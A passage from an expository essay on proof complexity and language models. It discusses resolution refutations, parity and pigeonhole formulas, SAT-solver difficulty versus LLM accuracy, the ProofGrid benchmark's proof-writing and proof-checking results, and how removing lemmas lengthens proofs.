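A conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion can't all be true. Proof by contradiction relies on this fact, which also lets us turn any deduction problem in propositional logic into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, where the task is to decide whether a set of statements can all be true together. Programs called SAT solvers can handle problems with thousands of variables, as well as puzzles like ZebraLogic's. The solvers record how much searching each problem took, which gives researchers a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any language model. Researchers don't yet know whether this measure predicts language models' errors.

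### Refuting a set of clauses

SAT solvers usually work on clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable (one of the letters) or its negation. In the running example, p→q becomes ¬p∨q, and (q∧r)→s becomes ¬q∨¬r∨s. To show that s follows, we add ¬s, which gives five clauses:

p, ¬p∨q, ¬p∨r, ¬q∨¬r∨s, ¬s

Resolution is a proof system with one rule: from A∨x and B∨¬x, infer A∨B. Either x or ¬x is false, so the rest of that clause has to be true. Five steps refute the set:

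1. From ¬q∨¬r∨s and ¬s, infer ¬q∨¬r.
2. From p and ¬p∨q, infer q.
3. From q and ¬q∨¬r, infer ¬r.
4. From p and ¬p∨r, infer r.
5. From r and ¬r, infer the empty clause, which can't be true.

The width of a refutation is the number of literals in its longest clause, here 3.

A modern solver guesses values for variables and follows the consequences until it reaches a conflict. It then uses resolution to derive a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses behind the conflict. When the solver reports "unsatisfiable", its run contains a resolution refutation. The number of conflicts roughly indicates the length of that refutation, though a shorter one may exist.

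In 2001, Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson proved that if a set of short clauses has a refutation with few steps, it also has a narrow one, meaning one with no very long clause. The narrow refutation may take many more steps. The theorem is most useful for showing that a set has no short refutation. If every refutation must contain a clause that mentions a fixed share of all the variables, then every refutation is exponentially long.

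### Why parity makes refutations long

Suppose three people meet. Ann says she shook an odd number of hands, while Ben and Cal each say they shook an even number. They can't all be right. Each handshake adds one to two people's counts, so the three counts must add up to an even number.

We write this as clauses using one variable for each possible handshake. If a guest at a larger party could have shaken hands with three others, it takes four clauses to say that the guest shook an odd number of hands: x∨y∨z, x∨¬y∨¬z, ¬x∨y∨¬z and ¬x∨¬y∨z. In general, it takes 2^(k−1) clauses with k literals each to say that an odd number of k possible handshakes happened, and the same number to say that an even number did.

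Resolution has no rule for addition. To combine the reports of a group of guests, a resolution proof has to derive clauses about the possible handshakes between the group and everyone else. The number of these handshakes depends on who can shake hands with whom, which we can draw as a graph. If the guests stand in two rows and can reach only their neighbours and the person opposite, the graph is a ladder. We can then add guests to the group one pair at a time, and only a few possible handshakes ever link the group to the rest, so the clauses stay short.

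In an expander, every group of up to half the guests has many links to the rest. Whatever order we choose, we eventually reach a very wide clause, and Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's theorem then implies that the refutation is exponentially long. Alasdair Urquhart had already proved such a bound in 1987.

These are called Tseitin formulas. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which introduces the ProofGrid benchmark, suggests that language models also struggle with them because nothing in the many small formulas indicates that they express parity.

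### Similar formulas, different solver effort

In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (July 2026), Lucky Verma used the two kinds of graph to vary a solver's effort while keeping the formulas almost the same size. Both kinds of graph give formulas with at most three literals per clause and about 2.7 clauses per variable. The formulas don't match exactly, because guests at the four corners of a ladder have only two neighbours, which makes about 20% of the ladder formula's clauses shorter.

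At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had a median of 5,550 conflicts on expander formulas and 117 on ladder formulas. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

Verma then gave three language models 60 formulas of each kind, with 12 to 30 variables, and asked whether each formula was satisfiable. The test also included 120 random formulas and three pigeonhole formulas, which state that n+1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, counting a missing answer as wrong. It also gives the median number of conflicts Glucose had on formulas with about 24 variables (30 for pigeonhole).

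| Formulas | Conflicts | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, expander | 113 | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Parity, ladder | 33 | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 11 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Pigeonhole | 157 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Solver effort didn't consistently predict the models' errors. Ladders take solvers less effort than expanders, but only two of the three models did better on them, Llama 3.3 by 20 points and Mistral by 17. Llama 4 did worse by 32. On average, the models scored 1.7 points higher on ladders, a difference well within chance. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, correct answers were slightly more common when Glucose ran into more conflicts (a correlation of 0.15). The number of clauses per variable didn't consistently predict errors either.

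Verma didn't measure refutation width for individual formulas. As both grow, expanders need wider refutations than ladders, so the comparison tests width and length together. Formula size was nearly constant within each comparison, so these results can't show how size affects accuracy.

At 12 to 24 variables, solver effort also differed much less than at 60, and expanders caused only about 3.5 times as many conflicts as ladders. The models' accuracy on larger formulas was too low to test a bigger difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that modest differences in solver effort don't determine these models' errors, but it doesn't show what effect a fiftyfold difference would have.

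Llama 4's scores on parity formulas may not reflect reasoning. It labeled every random formula satisfiable, including the 60 that weren't. Its 53% score on expanders could just mean that something about those formulas made it answer "unsatisfiable" more often. The test can't rule this out because it included no satisfiable parity formulas.

Llama 3.3's accuracy on pigeonhole formulas depended on how they were written. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the length or width of the shortest refutations, accuracy fell from 100% to 7%. Llama may have been recognizing the usual layout of a famous example. It also wrongly called 19% of satisfiable pigeonhole lookalikes unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of similar random formulas.

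A model could also use more tokens on harder formulas without getting them right. Verma counted the output tokens of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, to test this. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it used a median of 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it used more on expanders than on ladders, but the difference could have been due to chance. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, it reached the 16,384-token limit every time it gave an answer.

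Tao Jiang and Shaowei Cai take a more favourable view of proof complexity in *Beyond Clause Count*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. They found that parity formulas built on different graphs can differ substantially in how hard they are for language models, even with the same number of clauses. Llama 4's results on ladders and expanders fit that finding. But as Verma notes, Jiang and Cai's families also differ in their number of variables, text length and clause width. Their results therefore show that clause count alone doesn't explain difficulty, but they don't establish that refutation length does.

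### "Satisfiable" as the default answer

*Beyond Clause Count* also reports that overall accuracy often hides a strong preference for one answer, which for many models is "satisfiable". In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B got 53% of the hardest satisfiable formulas right and 16% of the unsatisfiable ones, 80% of which it called satisfiable. Even o4-mini, the strongest model in *SATBench* (2025), scored only 65% on hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where guessing would score 50%.

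Models made the same error on ProLoNg and FLD×2. When the clauses come from a set of premises and a negated conclusion, answering "satisfiable" means saying that the premises don't prove the conclusion.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested models on pairs of formulas. Each pair has an unsatisfiable formula and a version made satisfiable by one small edit, such as negating a literal or deleting a clause. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so one that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0% instead of 50%. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. Models without special training in reasoning typically scored below 20% at 25 variables.

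### The hard region of random 3-SAT

The best-known evidence that solver difficulty matters comes from random 3-SAT, in which each clause has three randomly chosen literals. When there are few clauses per variable, nearly every formula is satisfiable and a solver quickly finds a solution, while with many clauses nearly every formula is unsatisfiable and the solver quickly finds a contradiction. The shift happens sharply at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers take longest near this threshold.

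*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turned such formulas into puzzles about ordering food for a group. A model had to choose dishes that satisfied everyone or report that no choice would work. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well in the easy regions on either side of the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, still struggled near the threshold but did better there than the others did in the easy regions. Hazra and colleagues conclude that a problem's inherent hardness explains the decline better than its size or depth does.

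But these formulas have at most 10 variables, and lucky guesses can account for much of the pattern. A random assignment satisfies a three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 20 clauses about 7% of the time ((7/8)^20). With 80 clauses, a 10-variable formula has an expected 0.02 solutions, so "no choice works" is almost always correct. Near the threshold, with 43 clauses, a random assignment works only 0.3% of the time, and "no choice works" is not a reliable guess either.

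Hazra and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation for most of the models. Within both the easy and hard regions, these models' accuracy on satisfiable formulas rose with the share of assignments that were solutions. R1's accuracy didn't depend on that share, so its difficulty near the threshold is better evidence that search itself is hard for a model. Its written reasoning included real backtracking, but also slips such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses.

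Zhang, Chen and Chen found no such recovery beyond the threshold. Their formulas had 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable. At 3.5, where the formulas were satisfiable, most models were almost always right. From 5 upwards, their accuracy dropped towards zero because they kept answering "satisfiable". GPT-5 and o1 did much better, but they didn't show the solver's pattern either.

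The two studies differ in the size of their formulas and the form of the question, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. A formula with 75 variables and 5.5 clauses per variable has over 400 clauses, which is easy for a solver but a lot for a model to check. The formulas Hazra and colleagues used had at most 110 clauses.

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models are less accurate on problems that require a solver to make more decisions. Its formulas have 3 to 16 variables and always four clauses per variable, so formulas that need more decisions also tend to be longer. The decline in accuracy could come from either the number of decisions or the length.

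### Estimating difficulty from solutions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATURN*, needed a measure of difficulty so that they could train models on gradually harder SAT problems. They rejected the threshold on the grounds that it describes solvers' heuristics, not the trial and checking that people and language models do. For formulas with k variables and l clauses of n literals each, they use

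D = log₂(k) + 2 log₂(l) − n + k/n

More variables or clauses raise D, while longer clauses, which are easier to satisfy, lower it. Across four models, D accounted for an average of 67% of the variation in success between difficulty levels. All the problems are satisfiable and the model has to find a solution, so D has not been tested on refutations.

Liu and colleagues derive D by taking 2^n − 1 as the number of solutions, which is the number of ways to satisfy a single clause. D therefore doesn't quite measure the size of the solution space, although they describe it as an estimate of that size. The standard formula for the expected number of solutions fitted worst of the five measures they compared, at 29%.

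Their results for individual settings show more clearly what matters. For formulas with seven variables, which have 128 possible assignments, the table gives the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of three attempts, before and after training on SAT problems. The solution counts are rough estimates based on how the generator picks clauses, not figures from the paper.

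| Clauses | Literals per clause | Estimated solutions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 49.9 | 93.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 35 | 65.6 | 91.0 |
| 40 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 22.9 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 10.4 | 24.3 |
| 40 | 6 | 66 | 56.2 | 72.4 |

The formulas in the first and fourth rows have about the same number of solutions, but the trained model solved 93.3% of those with 20 clauses and only 24.3% of those with 40. The number of clauses therefore matters even when the number of solutions barely changes. Among the formulas with 40 clauses, those with six literals per clause have the most text and were by far the easiest. They are also easy to guess, since trying three random assignments on each would solve almost 90% of them, more than the model did even after training. A score on formulas with many solutions is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

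### A hard family and a hard problem

The bounds on resolution describe how refutations grow across a family of formulas. They don't give the difficulty of any particular formula, especially a small one. For example, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that refutations of random formulas with six clauses per variable almost always grow exponentially too, yet Glucose needed a median of only about 44 conflicts to refute such formulas with 60 variables.

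The bounds also apply only to resolution. A language model writes in ordinary language, so it can use the handshake argument, which takes a few lines however many guests there are. It has to identify that the clauses express parity, which is a different difficulty from writing an exponentially long proof.

Conversely, a problem can be easy for resolution but hard for a model. In 2-SAT, each clause has at most two literals. Resolving two such clauses never produces a longer one, so the width never exceeds 2, and solvers handle these formulas very quickly. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2-SAT formulas whose implications lead from some x to ¬x and back. With 5 clauses, six of the models were right at least 83% of the time. With 100 clauses, the seven models' scores ranged from 0 to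 77%, although a refutation takes fewer than 100 steps. The number of clauses or steps can explain that decline, but width can't, because it stayed the same.

The lower bounds for pigeonhole and parity formulas are theorems with no unproved assumptions, but claims that SAT itself needs exponential time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated this for 3-SAT. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, published that month, the refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The resolution bounds still hold, so a method fast enough to refute the hypothesis can't work by writing out resolution refutations.

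This removes the support for one explanation in *SATURN*. Liu and colleagues suggest that their training gains levelled off partly because SAT is NP-complete and the reasoning it requires grows exponentially, but NP-completeness alone does not imply exponential growth.

These studies seem to conflict mostly because other things changed along with solver effort. Guessing stops working near the 3-SAT threshold, and the formulas in *SATQuest* get longer as solver effort rises. When Verma kept size nearly constant, the link with solver effort disappeared. R1's trouble near the threshold is harder to explain this way. Verma's accuracy comparison can't show whether solver effort is the cause, because the only reasoning model in that part of the study, gpt-oss-120b, failed to answer 78% of the questions. Finding out would require testing a stronger reasoning model on ladder and expander formulas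 with about 60 variables, where the solver's effort differs almost fiftyfold, mixed with satisfiable versions of both.

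## Do models fail differently when writing, checking and completing proofs?

The number of steps a model has to get right is a cruder measure of difficulty than a solver's effort. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a proof of n steps right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is about 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200.

### What the formula assumes

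The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to contain an error, that errors are independent, and that any error makes the proof fail.

Real errors may cluster, as PRover's missing arrows did. Suppose half of the problems use a rule that the model often misapplies (p = 0.98), and the model makes no errors on the other half (p = 1). The average p is still 0.99, but accuracy at 200 steps is 51% instead of 13%, because many of the errors now fall in proofs that already contain an error.

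Self-correction slows the decline in accuracy, but the decline is still exponential. If the model corrects half of its errors, p rises from 0.99 to 0.995 and accuracy at 200 steps rises to 37%. If errors become more likely as the text gets longer, accuracy falls faster than pⁿ.

### One proof, four tasks

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) introduced ProofGrid, in which models write proofs, check them and restore missing parts. The extended version, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tests 24 models.

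Many of the problems use NDL, a natural deduction language small enough to explain in the prompt. Each line gives a conclusion, a rule and the statements that the rule uses. If the premises are P, P→Q, P→R and (Q∧R)→S, in that order, the proof that the thief fled looks like this:

```
Q BY mp on premise-2, premise-1;
R BY mp on premise-3, premise-1;
(Q & R) BY both on Q, R;
S BY mp on premise-4, (Q & R)
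```

Here "mp" is modus ponens and "both" joins two statements with "and". A subproof begins with "assume", and curly brackets show where its assumption holds.

| Task | What the model gets | What it has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The premises and S | A whole proof |
| Checking | A proof that may contain an error | A verdict and, for a faulty proof, the first error |
| Masked-step recovery | Lines such as `S BY MASK1 on premise-4, MASK2` | `mp` and `(Q & R)` |
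| Gap-filling | The proof with `GAP-1` in place of lines 2 and 3 | The missing lines |

A completed proof doesn't have to match the original. A program inserts the model's answers and checks whether the result proves the goal.

The basic problems are small. A typical writing problem has three letters, and the proofs in the other tasks have a median length of 25 to 40 lines.

### Strict and lenient scores

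A model can find a sound argument and still write a proof that a strict checker rejects. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained in English how to prove one large formula, but its proof failed near the top because it read a chain of "and" statements as grouped to the left, while NDL groups them to the right.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built an instrumented checker that tolerates small slips. It repairs missing brackets and semicolons. It also accepts mistakes such as writing B∧A for A∧B, or using the rule for the left half of an "and" statement to extract the right half. It stops at the first error it doesn't tolerate, such as a step that relies on a statement the proof hasn't established. Like PrOntoQA's step scoring, this shows where a proof first goes wrong.

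Each pair in the table gives the strict score and then the lenient one, in percent. Checking has one score, for which the model must give the right verdict and locate the error. The last column gives scores on a harder set of writing problems, described below.

| Model | Writing | Checking | Masks | Gaps | Circuit proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 99 | 94 | 97 / 98 | 89 / 92 | 44 / 94 |
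| GPT-5.2 | 84 / 98 | 92 | 82 / 90 | 84 / 93 | 12 / 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 / 99 | 92 | 87 / 89 | 88 / 94 | 10 / 14 |
| o3 | 53 / 80 | 82 | 69 / 75 | 56 / 77 | 6 / 39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21 / 60 | 73 | 37 / 54 | 24 / 46 | 0 / 9 |
| GPT-4o | 10 / 15 | 23 | 4 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

On the basic writing problems, lenient checking raised scores by 19 points on average. DeepSeek R1 gained the most, at 39 points, and the strongest and weakest models gained the least. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are better at planning a proof than at executing it. Weak models gain little because they rarely have a sound plan, and the best models gain little because they make few mistakes. For GPT-5.2, 79 repairs across 400 proofs rescued about 56 of them. Hermes 4 needed 2,770 repairs and still got only 32% right.

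This is good evidence that strict scores understate models' competence by a lot, but where to draw the line between planning and execution is partly a choice. Someone who extracts C from A∧C with the rule for the left half has arguably misunderstood the rule. A high lenient score also doesn't prove that a model planned anything. The researchers didn't systematically grade the plans models wrote in English, and some of those plans were wrong.

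The circuit problems show how small mistakes accumulate over a long proof. The task is to prove that a circuit with a wrong output has at least one faulty gate, and the proofs are about ten times as long as those for the basic problems. GPT-5.2's lenient score is only 11 points lower than on the basic problems, but its strict score is 72 points lower.

GPT-5.2 made about 7.6 forgivable slips per 100 lines on these problems. If the slips were independent, only about 1% of 60-line proofs would contain none, and most circuit proofs are probably longer than that. Yet about 14% (12 of every 87) of its otherwise acceptable proofs passed the strict checker. So the slips must cluster, perhaps because a model that misreads a rule misuses it throughout the proof.

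### How accuracy changes with length

Proof length is hard to use as a predictor of failure when models write proofs, because the model's own output determines the length. On the circuit problems, the median length of all proofs was on average about 1.5 times the median for correct ones. A model that can't find a proof often writes more, so failure causes the extra length in some long proofs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead compared accuracy on these problems with the number of symbols in the premises and goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed nearly perfect on the largest problems, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40%.

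In the other tasks, the researchers fix the length of the proof:

- **Checking:** The ten best models declined only slightly on proofs of up to about 50 lines, and the rest somewhat more.
- **Masks:** Most of the top ten declined, though Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly did. Nearly all of the other 14 models were close to zero by 30 to 35 lines.
- **Gaps:** Every model declined, and many of the weaker ones were close to zero at around 40 lines.

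The gap-filling curve is hard to interpret because long proofs tended to have a smaller share of their text removed. The share ranged from 30% to 99%, and at 99% the model has to write almost the whole proof. Long proofs were easier in this respect, which hides part of the effect of length and probably explains why some models improved slightly on the longest proofs. A plot of accuracy against the missing share has a similar problem, since the proofs with the largest shares missing tend to be short.

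Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the writing problems right but only 75% of the gap problems, even though the gap problems supply part of the proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that a model filling gaps has to work out and follow somebody else's plan. That may explain the lower score, but the two sets use different problems, and formatting also lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4 failed to return a valid set of answers for 135 of the 200 gap problems.

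### Is recognizing a step easier than producing it?

Filling in masks is like checking a correct proof, because the model has to get every one right. If it avoids a false alarm on each line with probability p, it approves a correct proof of N lines with probability p^N. If it fills each mask correctly with probability q, it restores a proof containing M masks with probability q^M. Checking a faulty proof is different because the model only has to get as far as the first error.

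Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that a model's chance of filling a mask correctly (q) is lower than its chance of checking a line correctly (p), because filling a mask means producing an exact formula, while checking only means recognizing one. In their illustration, p is 0.999 and q is 0.99, so a model would approve 94% of correct 60-line proofs but restore only 55% of proofs with 60 masks.

The scores don't support a tenfold difference in error rates between checking and completing proofs. The checked proofs have a median of 29 lines, and the masked ones have roughly 40 masks. If every failure came from a single line or mask, GPT-5.2's scores of 92% and 90% would imply an error rate of about 0.3% per line or mask in both tasks. For o3, both rates would be about 0.7%. If we count only o3's verdicts and ignore whether it located the error, its checking score rises to 92% and its checking error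 rate drops to 0.3%, which still leaves less than a threefold difference between the tasks.

Some mask errors do fit the explanation. GPT-5 left out 109 masks, and 17 times it put a rule name where only a formula could go. Checking a proof doesn't require similar bookkeeping.

Checking errors may also depend more on which rules a proof uses than on how long it is. Several rules in NDL require two formulas to be complementary, meaning that one is the negation of the other. GPT-5 rejected a correct step, claiming that B was not complementary to ¬B. If it repeated this error, it would fail on short proofs that use such a step but could still check longer proofs correctly if they don't use one.

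Proofs of up to 50 lines are too short to test the formula for checking. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per line, accuracy on correct proofs would fall only from 99.5% at 5 lines to 95% at 50. Each bin has at least 30 proofs, but that is too few to detect such a small drop reliably.

### Proofs with hundreds of lines

ProofGrid also has challenge sets of 50 long proofs each. The proofs to be checked have 720 to 987 lines, with subproofs at an average nesting depth of 5.3. The masked proofs and the proofs with gaps each have a median length of about 400 lines, but each missing part is easier to restore than in the basic set. In the masked proofs, 0.1% of the steps are completely hidden, compared with 16% in the basic set.

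The table compares the scores with what pⁿ would predict. Each prediction is the model's score on the basic set raised to the power of the ratio of the median lengths. For checking, the long proofs are about 28 times as long as the basic ones, so 92% becomes 0.92²⁸, or about 9%.

| Model | Checking: predicted | Checking: actual | Masks: predicted | Masks: actual | Gaps: predicted | Gaps: actual |
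|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 65% | 15% | 6% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 64% | 19% | 32% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 48% | 72% | 34% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 44% | – | 38% | – | 51% |

(GPT-5.4 wasn't among the 24 models tested on the basic sets. GPT-5.5 and later models may do better.)

Checking scores fell much less than they would if errors were independent, while five of the six scores for masks and gaps were lower than predicted on that assumption. The predictions are rough, especially where the basic score is close to 100%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score on the basic masks were 96% instead of 98%, the predicted score would fall from 72% to 52%. Most of the actual scores also have a margin of error of about 13 points.

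All four models scored lower on checking than a model that always answered "correct", which would get 82% of the verdicts right because only 9 of the 50 proofs contain an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 26 verdicts right (52%). At most 9 of its 24 wrong verdicts can be missed errors, so it rejected between 15 and 24 correct proofs. That is 0.6 to 1.1 false alarms per thousand lines, close to the one per thousand (0.1%) in the researchers' illustration, so the formula may describe this model's false alarms quite well.

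A model can also approve a correct proof without checking it carefully. In another set of 300 proofs, 53 of them faulty, DeepSeek Reasoner scored 72% overall but 17% on the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% overall and 75% on the faulty ones.

Many failures on the long completion tasks weren't errors in a particular step. Claude Opus 4.5 returned no meaningful answer for about half of the gap problems. On the masks, any run that took longer than 30 minutes counted as a failure. The formula can't predict these failures from a model's accuracy on single steps.

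Length hardly predicted success within the long gap-filling set. The correlations were −0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for GPT-5.2. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that the average size of the gaps matters more, but they haven't tested this. With 50 problems, a correlation near zero is uncertain by almost 0.3 in either direction, so length could still have a moderate effect.

The ranking of the models also reverses between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at checking and the worst at both kinds of completion, and GPT-5.4 was the opposite. A single score for "reasoning about proofs" would not show this difference.

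### Errors a model can recognize

The best evidence against independent errors comes from a set of 300 harder proof-writing problems, including the parity and pigeonhole problems from the previous section. At each step, a model can write any conclusion that follows from up to five earlier statements, without naming a rule, and a solver checks it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 72% of its proofs correct.

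Claude Opus 4.5 made about 1,659 logical errors on this set, all in 91 of its proofs, an average of about 18 each. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly across 300 proofs of equal length, fewer than 1% of the proofs would have had none, but 44% of Claude's proofs were completely correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were almost as concentrated, with about 1,046 in 61 proofs. Differences in proof length and difficulty would cause some clustering, but not nearly this much.

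Many of these errors are elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models, for a total of 928 steps. They then asked the model that had written each step whether its conclusion followed. The models correctly answered no every time, gave suitable counterexamples and rated most of the errors as trivial.

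A model that always answered "no" would have flagged these errors too, but it couldn't have produced the counterexamples. The models evidently had the knowledge to avoid the errors but didn't apply it while writing. Checking each step separately might therefore help fix many proofs. The experiment doesn't show how many, because it included no correct steps and couldn't measure false alarms. A model would also have to replace each faulty step it found, and without a workable plan it still couldn't finish the proof.

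### Hilbert-style proofs

ProofGrid also asks models to write Hilbert-style proofs, named after the mathematician David Hilbert. These rely mostly on axioms and modus ponens, without subproofs. Each axiom is a pattern that the writer can fill in with any formulas. Two common ones are:

- A→(B→A)
- (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C))

In natural deduction, proving p→p takes one step: assume p, then discharge the assumption. With these two axioms, it takes five lines:

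1. p→((p→p)→p), by the first axiom.
2. (p→((p→p)→p))→((p→(p→p))→(p→p)), by the second axiom.
3. (p→(p→p))→(p→p), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. p→(p→p), by the first axiom.
5. p→p, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.

Each line is easy to check, but it is hard to see from the goal that line 1 should use p→p in place of B. Choosing a lemma for a cut is hard for the same reason.

Proofs also get longer without subproofs. The textbook translation replaces every statement X under an assumption p with p→X. Each use of modus ponens in the subproof then takes three lines, so each level of nesting roughly triples the length. A subproof nested five levels deep would become about 243 times as long (3⁵), though a shorter proof may exist.

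*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* lists "low-level proof synthesis" among the tasks still far from solved, and writing Hilbert-style proofs is a clear example. A low score could come from the extra lines these proofs need or from the difficulty of choosing the right axioms. To separate these causes, researchers could give models the axiom lines and ask only for the modus ponens steps. If accuracy still fell as the proofs got longer, choosing the axioms couldn't be the only cause.

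## How much longer does a proof get without lemmas?

A Hilbert-style proof is long because it has no subproofs. Leaving out lemmas can lengthen a proof far more, because the proof may have to repeat a lemma's whole argument everywhere it needs the result.

### Twenty lemmas

Ten chained copies of the running example, each using the previous result twice, took 40 steps as a graph and 4,092 as a tree. The chain can be extended to twenty copies, with each copy's result treated as a lemma and the first p derived in one step from o and o→p.

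With the lemmas, this proof has 81 steps, one for p and four for each lemma. Inlining the lemmas, which means replacing every use of a lemma with its proof, turns the whole proof into a tree. The proof of lemma 20 then contains two copies of the proof of lemma 19, four of the proof of lemma 18, and 2^20 copies of the step that derives p.

| Lemmas | Steps with lemmas | Steps as a tree | Copies of the first step | Depth (both) |
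|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 156 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 41 | 5,116 | 1,024 | 31 |
| 20 | 81 | 5,242,876 | 1,048,576 | 61 |

Both versions have the same premises, conclusion and depth, but with 20 lemmas the tree has about 65,000 times as many steps. Predictions based on depth would therefore give both versions the same difficulty, while predictions based on size would give them very different difficulty.

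In a line-by-line format such as NDL, a language model can avoid the longer proof by proving s once and citing that line twice, even if s is not labeled a lemma.

### Removing one lemma

The copies appear when cut elimination removes a lemma with more than one use. Suppose a detective proves that the thief came in by the door, the window or the roof, written D∨(W∨R). She also shows that each route sets off the alarm, and concludes that the alarm rang. Her proof ends with a cut whose lemma is D∨(W∨R). Buss (2013), in *Cut Elimination In Situ*, works through a lemma of this form, and in the detective's case the reduction goes as follows:

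1. Take the proof of D∨(W∨R) and leave out the steps that join the three possibilities with "or". What remains proves the list "D, W, R", meaning that at least one of them is true.
2. Cut on D. The door sets off the alarm, so the list becomes "alarm, W, R".
3. Cut on W, which leaves "alarm, R".
4. Cut on R, which leaves "alarm".

The original proof had one cut and two steps that combined the three cases. The new proof has three cuts, each on a single letter, so it is no longer than the original.

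Now suppose the detective uses the lemma again, to show that the thief left footprints, because every route crosses a flower bed. The new proof needs two series of cuts, both starting from the list "D, W, R", so in a tree the whole proof of that list has to appear twice. If that proof uses another lemma twice, removing that lemma doubles the copies again. Carbone describes the typical result as a much larger proof with a much simpler structure, built from many copies of the same subproof.

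Storing the new proof as a graph avoids some of this growth. Buss proves that in propositional logic, one can strip the outermost layer of "or" (or of "and") from every lemma at once without more than doubling the number of lines. Lemmas that alternate between "and" and "or" need several rounds, however, and each round turns a tree into a graph. Unfolding that graph into a tree for the next round can reintroduce the copies.

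### Beyond any fixed tower of exponentials

With quantifiers such as "all", the growth is far worse, and a graph no longer helps. For example, suppose a number is reachable if we can get to it from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. The premises are that 0 is reachable, that x+1 is reachable whenever x is, and some basic facts about addition and powers of two. The task is to prove that some large number N is reachable.

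Without lemmas, the proof must apply the second premise to every number below N. A proof that skipped some number n would use only facts that still hold when just the numbers up to n are reachable, so it couldn't prove that N is reachable. Each of the N applications is to a different number, so a graph has no repeated steps to merge.

A lemma about doubling shortens the proof. Let J(x) be the claim that for every reachable y, y + 2^x is also reachable. J(0) follows from the second premise. Applying J(x) twice adds 2^x + 2^x = 2^(x+1), so J(x) implies J(x+1). Sixteen such steps prove J(16), and hence that 65,536 is reachable.

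We can repeat the trick one level up. Let K(x) be the claim that for every y, J(y) implies J(y + 2^x). Sixteen doublings now prove K(16), which yields J(65,536). The proof can therefore reach 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Each further level adds another exponential to the number a short proof can reach.

*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) uses this construction, traces it to Gentzen, and credits Statman and Orevkov with the original lower bounds on the size of cut-free proofs. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a sequence of formulas whose proofs grow only linearly with cuts, but outgrow every tower of exponentials of fixed height without them. For the sixth formula, a proof with cuts needs at most 253 lines, while a refutation by resolution needs at least 10^19,200 clauses.

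Buss also shows that the height of the tower is roughly the number of levels of connectives and quantifiers nested inside the most complex lemma. Known upper bounds nearly match this height. The complexity of the lemmas can therefore matter much more than their number.

In these examples, depth grows enormously along with size. If every step has at most two inputs, a tree of depth h has fewer than 2^h steps. A tree whose size is a tower of exponentials must therefore have a depth of at least a tower with one fewer exponential, which is still enormous. Inlining the lemmas in the 20-lemma proof increased its size but not its depth, because it only copied branches. In the reachability proof, removing the lemmas also makes the longest path much longer.

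### Boolos's advice

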